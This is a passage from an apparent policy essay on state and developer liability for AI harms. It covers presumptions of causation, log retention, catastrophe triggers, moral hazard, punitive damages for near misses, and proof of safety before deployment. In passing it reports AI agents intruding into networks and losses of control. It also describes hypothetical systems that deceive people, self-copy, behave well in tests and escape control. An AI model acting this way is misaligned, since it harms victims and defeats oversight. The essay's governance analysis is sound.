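One remedy is a presumption, which lets a court treat a fact as proved until the defendant disproves it. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court must presume causation if a product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. It must also presume causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. Under an AI treaty based on strict liability, claimants would not need to prove a defect. Courts could presume, for example, that an agent caused any loss of data within 48 hours of entering a network, unless the developer showed that the loss had an unrelated cause, such as a disk failure.

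A 1990 American law goes further for people who lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada and later developed certain cancers. They must prove where they lived and what illness they have, but not that fallout caused it. In a Substack essay, aashishreddy argues that AI liability also requires legal presumptions, along with transparency rules that would let investigators reconstruct what happened. The essay contrasts the clear path from a reactor's failure to the harm with the several steps between a model's output and a biological attack. Without such rules, it argues, liability would not be credible enough for an insurance market to form.

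A treaty could also reverse the burden of proof, as the International Court of Justice did in 2022 for part of a dispute between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Uganda had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri, so the court required it to show that particular injuries there had not resulted from its failures as the occupying power. A state has less control over its AI companies than an army has over occupied territory, but it can order them to hand over records. The claimant should still have to produce some evidence pointing to a developer in that state, such as a server address. Otherwise a government could accuse every country with an AI industry after each cyber attack, and no accused country could prove that its companies' agents were not involved.

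These remedies work better with reliable logs. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it would not have covered the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. Six months may also be too short. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June 2026, and the company did not notify Medicare until September.

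An AI treaty could require developers to keep logs for several years, with copies stored where the agents cannot alter them. If a developer failed to produce its logs, the court could assume that they supported the claimant. Independent experts could examine the logs in confidence to protect trade secrets. Such a rule would not help when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer, because the developer would have no logs of what the model did.

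When several parties contribute to damage, a claimant may be unable to prove how much each one caused. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting an AI model and the person using it could each be liable for the whole loss. Under the Paris Convention, if a nuclear incident and some other event together cause damage that nobody can reasonably separate, the nuclear operator pays for all of it. Under a similar rule for AI, if an AI agent and an ordinary criminal had both been in a hospital's network, the developer would pay for any damage that could have come from either.

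The California Supreme Court divided the cost differently in a 1980 case about a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters could not show which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. This was fairly reasonable because the drug was much the same whoever made it. It would be less fair for AI, because one company's agents may be far more likely than another's to break into a network.

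### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

The International Court of Justice considered a harder problem of causation in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. It said that a state seeking compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between another state's breach and its own loss, and considered this standard flexible enough for climate change. The court rejected both the argument by some participants that climate change was too diffuse for anyone to prove what had caused a particular loss and the argument by others that the court should presume the connection. Scientists can often show whether climate change caused an event. The claimant must then establish how far a particular state or group of states caused the damage.

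A state can be liable even if other states contributed to the damage. The injured state can claim against only one of them, and a court can make each pay for part of the damage. In its opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice noted that scientists can calculate each country's total contribution to emissions. If the extent of the loss is uncertain, a court may in exceptional cases award a global sum, which is a single figure within the range that the evidence supports. In the Congo's case against Uganda, the court awarded three such sums totalling $325 million, although the Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. A country whose hospitals had lost their records might receive something without proving the cost of every lost file.

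The opinion is not binding and concerns compensation for breaches, not for harm caused by lawful activity. It would therefore be most useful for a claim that a state had failed to supervise its AI companies. The court held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even if the companies' conduct is not treated as the state's own. Australia could make the same argument about a failure to regulate OpenAI, but it would still have to show a causal link between poor supervision and the intrusion, because the court said that causation "cannot be presumed". An AI treaty could still include a presumption of causation, because the court was applying the general rules, which states can usually change by agreement.

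The court's reasoning about several contributors is harder to apply to AI. Climate change has countless sources, but emissions can be added up in tonnes and much of the data is public. Private companies hold the records of an AI intrusion, even though it may have only one source. If one company's agent stole a password and another's used it to delete a hospital's files, a court would have no common unit for measuring their contributions and would have to divide the loss by its own judgment.

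### A scheme for catastrophes only

Some of these problems would be smaller if states promised to pay only for catastrophes. Hundreds of deaths would clearly count as damage, and governments would have strong reasons to investigate the cause. Trout and the Future of Life Institute limit their proposals for company liability to catastrophes, and aashishreddy wants governments to cover losses on the scale of an engineered pandemic.

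The difficulty is defining the trigger, the test that decides whether the scheme applies. A minimum loss is a simple test but can produce harsh results. With a threshold of $1 billion in property damage, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's bill, victims of a $990 million accident would get nothing from the scheme, even though victims of a $1.01 billion accident could claim all their losses.

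A trigger can also exclude events that most people would expect it to cover. American rules for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" require both a substantial release of radiation beyond the site and substantial damage, and the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to help pay for the response to epidemics. A payout for Ebola required, among other conditions, at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, nearly all of them there, so the bonds paid nothing for it.

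The definition could describe the event instead of setting a fixed threshold, but this would lead to more disputes. Article XXI of the Space Liability Convention refers to damage that presents "a large-scale danger to human life" or seriously interferes with people's living conditions or "the functioning of vital centres". Its vagueness does little harm because states only have to consider sending help. If billions of dollars depended on the wording, governments would argue over whether a stock exchange or a regional hospital was a vital centre.

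Near misses would be a problem under either approach. If Ireland spent $300 million on shutting down data centres and prevented an attack on Europe's power grids, it would receive no compensation because the damage never occurred. A treaty could cover such spending by borrowing the nuclear rule on grave and imminent threats, but somebody would have to judge what the AI agent would have done if nobody had stopped it.

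The state that would have to pay should not decide whether harm counts as damage. An independent panel could decide using measures that outsiders can check, such as the number of deaths or the number of people without electricity for more than a day. The panel would still need the developer's logs to decide whether an AI system was the cause.

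## Whether liability can deter a loss larger than anyone can pay

Liability is supposed to prevent accidents as well as compensate for them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that holding AI's creators liable was "the best way to guarantee safety", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The argument becomes less convincing as the possible loss grows, because those held liable cannot pay more than they have.

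### What a precaution is worth to whoever pays

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it might owe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that such a defendant disregards any liability beyond its assets. A simple formula gives the expected cost of an accident to the party that would have to pay:

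p × min(D, A)

The probability of the accident is p, the damage is D, and the most the party can lose is A. To that party, a precaution is worth the reduction in p multiplied by min(D, A), the smaller of D and A. A precaution that prevents the accident altogether is therefore worth p × min(D, A).

Suppose a test of an AI model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $2 trillion loss, and a precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent.

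| Who bears the loss | Most it can lose | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $2 trillion | $10 billion |
| A state able to pay $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| A firm worth $100 billion, with no cap | $100 billion | $500 million |
| A firm whose liability is capped at $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million |

If the precaution costs $200 million, the uncapped firm would take it voluntarily but the capped firm would not, although society would gain fifty times the cost. If it costs $1 billion, only the state has enough at stake to want it. But the state does not run the test, so it would have to order the firm to take the precaution or charge it for refusing.

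The example supports making states liable and counts against capping what firms owe. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that the American cap on nuclear liability does not limit the harm an accident can do. Weil argues that such a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, not to reduce the risk. But *Catastrophic Liability* also suggests that a cap could persuade AI companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. A government that offered the cap only to companies it had certified would weaken their financial incentive to prevent accidents, but might still make accidents less likely.

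Even a state has no financial reason to take some worthwhile precautions. Suppose a different measure left the chance of an accident at 1 per cent but cut the damage from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. Society would again gain $10 billion. The state that can pay at most $1 trillion would gain nothing, because it would pay $1 trillion for an accident either way.

A firm may have more to lose than its current assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. Those profits could be most of the value of an AI company that expects to grow quickly. But in the same model, a firm that is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident takes even less care than one would expect from its limited assets. An AI developer that fears losing the race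 to its rivals may be in that position.

### Whether governments respond to the threat of paying

The cost of an accident would fall on taxpayers, perhaps under a later government, rather than on the officials who would have to order precautions. Weil thinks that officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones, and that liability would therefore do little to control the most dangerous AI systems if governments nationalised them.

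Delay and doubt about enforcement also reduce the $5 billion in the example. If the state would have to pay only after 20 years and discounts future costs by 5 per cent a year, the precaution is worth about $1.9 billion to it today. If it also sees only a one-in-five chance of being made to pay, the value falls to about $380 million, less than the precaution is worth to the uncapped firm. A treaty with a binding tribunal would therefore deter governments much more than one with a commission that can only recommend payment.

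Research on natural disasters gives some reason to doubt that governments would invest enough in preventing AI accidents. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. Voters might similarly give a government little credit for preventing an AI accident.

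A government may also try to protect a successful national company by disputing foreign claims or by relaxing its supervision to help the company compete. Tran warns that state-backed compensation could contribute to a "race to the bottom" in AI regulation. Countries might, for example, attract developers by offering public cover on easy terms.

The present US administration has put some direct pressure on developers. On 9 October 2026 its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. But according to Eastland, it specified no consequences for companies that did not comply.

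### How state backing can make firms less careful

People who are protected from a loss tend to take less care to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. If a state pays for all damage above $1.5 billion, the developer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. A treaty that made the state liable could therefore make accidents more likely unless the state supervised the developer closely or recovered the money from it.

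A government would not remove the problem by refusing to promise any money. As Trout explains, it cannot credibly commit to letting a critical industry fail or leaving disaster victims without help. Companies know this and may take risks expecting a rescue, as banks did before the 2008 financial crisis.

An explicit promise at least lets the government ask for something in return. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests security requirements, transparency rules and contributions from the industry. It argues that public backing under the Price-Anderson Act gave private insurers the confidence to cover more nuclear risk than they otherwise would have, while power companies remained accountable. Insurers may need similar encouragement now, since *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them as withdrawing from AI.

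The price a government charges for indemnity matters, and governments have often set it badly. Trout (2024) explains in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the American government charged nuclear operators for indemnity by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Two plants with the same maximum output paid the same fee even if one was much safer. Once a plant's design was settled, its operator could not lower the fee by taking more care.

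The federal terrorism insurance programme set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 has a similar flaw. It charges roughly flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that it created moral hazard among insurers compared with similar programmes in other rich countries. Concern about moral hazard was also a reason the United States phased out its nuclear indemnity.

### Evidence from reactors, rockets and oil wells

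Direct evidence on whether liability ceilings changed nuclear safety is hard to find. Almost all American power reactors have operated under a ceiling, so there is no good American comparison group. Congress began phasing out the federal indemnity in 1975, but the Three Mile Island accident four years later led to stricter regulation and industry inspections. Any later improvement in safety could have come from those changes rather than from the phase-out.

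Japan's experience shows that unlimited liability alone does not ensure that a nuclear operator takes adequate precautions. In 2008 Tepco calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike its Fukushima plant, but it had not built adequate defences by March 2011. Liability may still have had some effect on Tepco, since the company may have doubted the calculation or expected the government to rescue it.

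The effect of launch indemnities is equally hard to measure. A 1988 American law required launch companies to insure against the largest loss regulators considered probable, up to $500 million. For claims above that, the government promised to seek money from Congress, up to a second limit. Accidents that harm bystanders have been too rare in commercial launches to show whether the promise made companies less careful.

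Better evidence comes from the oil industry. Judson Boomhower, an economist, studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers provide a bond or similar security for environmental damage. The rule took effect for producers at different times, in a nearly random order, so he could compare those it already covered with those it did not. About 5 per cent of producers left the industry immediately, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Groundwater contamination and other environmental problems then declined sharply.

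This is good evidence that a firm behaves differently when it can no longer escape its debts through bankruptcy. But the rule did not affect production by the largest fifth of firms, and leading AI developers are more like those firms than like small drillers. Leaks from wells are also common enough for a company to learn from them, unlike a $2 trillion accident.

Liability without compulsory insurance can even push dangerous work into smaller companies. In a study of industries with slow-acting hazards, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could similarly move its riskiest tests to a subsidiary with few assets. Both studies support compulsory insurance or a parent company's guarantee. Neither examined whether governments take more care when they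 are liable.

### Punitive damages for the accident that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to catastrophe, so that companies pay for the catastrophic risk those accidents reveal.

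Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But neither the developer nor the drug company intended the deception, and a system that deceives people might have done something far worse. Weil would also charge the company for that danger.

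Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the victim's loss, and CT is the total loss in all the cases that courts can compensate. The last fraction compares EP, the strength of the link between this victim's injury and the catastrophic risk, with EA, the average for all such injuries. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth.

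In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of a $2 trillion loss makes N about $20 billion. Suppose the model's smaller accidents cause $100 million of damage, of which $10 million falls on one hospital. The hospital would receive punitive damages of $2 billion if the link between its injury and the catastrophic risk is average, and $1 billion if the link is half as strong. The precaution that halves the risk would cut N to about $10 billion and save the developer $10 billion in expected punitive damages, which is what the precaution is worth to society.

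The calculation works only if the developer can pay, so small accidents must be much more common than catastrophes. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm up to 1,000 times the most that anyone could insure. With $1.5 billion of insurance, the limit would be $1.5 trillion, but it would fall to $15 billion if there were ten small accidents per catastrophe, which is less than 1 per cent of the loss in the example. Compulsory insurance would help by raising the amount a developer could pay. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk by Weil describes insurance requirements that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

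Courts would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts identify possible routes to a catastrophe, then test whether the model could take each one and how likely it would be to. The estimate should reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model.

Trout has four objections:

- using punitive damages in this way would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process;
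- courts might struggle to find small accidents that are connected to the catastrophic risk;
- their estimates would vary widely and miss much of the available information;
- developers might get more value from better lawyers than from better safety research.

The most serious problem seems to be that a developer could train its model to avoid small, visible accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and says the formula must therefore give great weight to how closely each accident is linked to the larger risk.

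California's allegation of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI suggests that warnings are now fairly common. But these warnings may come mostly from models that don't try to hide what they are doing. Weil himself points out that a more aware system might behave well until it could escape human control. Such a system might give no warning, so courts would have no small case in which to award punitive damages.

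### Could states charge one another for the risk?

States could not simply copy Weil's proposal for punitive damages, because international courts do not award them. The International Court of Justice has held that compensation should not be punitive, and the Space Liability Convention provides only for compensation that restores the victim. States would have to create punitive damages by treaty.

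One possibility is to charge states for near misses. If a developer lost control of a dangerous model but stopped it before it did much harm, the developer's state would pay into an international fund according to how bad the accident could have been. Paying the fund instead of the victim would avoid giving a $2 billion windfall to a victim with small losses, such as a single hospital. But governments would have a strong reason to keep near misses secret. A large discount for prompt disclosure would weaken that incentive, provided states paid the full charge for incidents discovered in other ways.

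Governments could also charge for the risk before any accident. Trout proposes that the American government indemnify AI developers for uninsurable risks and charge a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on its danger. If states applied this to one another, the government in the example would owe $20 billion for a test with a 1 per cent chance of a $2 trillion loss, or $10 billion with the precaution. It would then have the full social incentive to require the precaution, even though it could never pay $2 trillion.

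Getting honest estimates would be much harder than calculating the fee from them. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty if most of the other respondents are honest too. The government could leave out a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee.

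Trout acknowledges that the method is vulnerable to collusion and needs more testing. The problem would be worse between rival governments. Washington might suspect that Chinese experts were exaggerating the danger of American models, and Beijing might suspect the reverse. An estimate ten times too high would raise the fee from $20 billion to $200 billion.

Governments would find it easier to agree on a fee based on computing power, much as the nuclear supplementary fund relies mainly on reactor capacity. But such a fee would repeat the flaw in the old American nuclear fee, because it would give a state a reason to host less training but no reason to make that training safer.

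### The case for proof of safety first

Supporters of international red lines think payment after the event is the wrong tool for the worst risks. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by campaigners on the OECD's AI policy website, accepts that liability, fines and criminal penalties may address some harms. But it argues that they "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control", and that developers should therefore have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross certain lines, such as copying themselves without human approval.

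Compensation assumes that the damage eventually stops and that people can then repair it. If an AI system escaped permanently, payment would not bring it back under control. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, where participants warned that the chance to intervene could quickly disappear once a system could deceive people or secure its own survival.

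The formula shows another weakness of liability, which is that its effect depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose the true chance of the $2 trillion accident is 1 per cent, but an optimistic developer puts it at 0.001 per cent. Even if the developer could pay the whole $2 trillion, halving the risk would seem worth only $10 million to it. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many start-ups. Under a system of prior approval, the developer would have to convince someone who does not share its optimism.

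The campaigners take nuclear licensing as their model. Before starting a reactor, an operator must show that a serious failure is extremely unlikely, even if nobody yet knows how to build a reactor that meets the standard. They argue that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can currently achieve. They concede that the developers of today's language models probably could not prove compliance. Some models would then have to wait for new methods, which the campaigners consider better than exposing everyone to a risk that the developers do not understand.

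Participants at the London meeting discussed a more gradual version, in which stricter limits would apply automatically once a system reached a certain level of ability, and development might have to slow or stop. The developer would present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The practical objections are serious. Regulators could define self-copying fairly precisely, but they would find it harder to distinguish a dangerous attempt to gain power from an agent's ordinary search for more computing time. A model might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Weil doubts that any rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of ability could ensure safety, because even the leading companies do not know how to make such models safe. He thinks liability avoids this problem by making the people who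 know most about a model bear the cost of its risks.

Weil's objection is a good reason not to rely on detailed technical rules, but is less persuasive against a requirement to prove safety. If even the developer cannot show that its model is safe, making the developer promise money it does not have will not protect anyone. For a loss that nobody could reverse or pay for, the campaigners have the stronger argument. Their proposal still depends on governments enforcing it, and the London participants expected governments to invoke national security and accept superficial oversight to win the AI race.

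### Combining liability with prior approval

A government can combine approval with liability. American regulators license a commercial rocket launch only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 0.0001. The company must also have insurance or other financial security, and the United States remains liable to foreign victims under the Space Liability Convention.

An AI treaty could work the same way. A government would have to approve the most dangerous tests in advance, and would still owe compensation if an approved test went wrong. This liability would give the government a financial reason to examine the safety case properly. The developer should not be able to use the approval as a defence, because it might then stop looking for dangers the regulator had missed.

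Scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give liability an important but secondary role, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) rejects that ranking in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. But he has also written that if warnings turn out to be rare, governments may need an approval system like the one for new medicines. So they disagree partly about how often a dangerous AI system would cause a small accident before a large one.

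Both sides accept that liability after the event has a limit. Weil writes that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that courts might stop working after a catastrophe well short of that. Making states liable does not solve this because, as Trout notes, governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. Unlike a promise of compensation, a fee, a near-miss charge or a refused licence could still influence a developer before a disaster on that scale.
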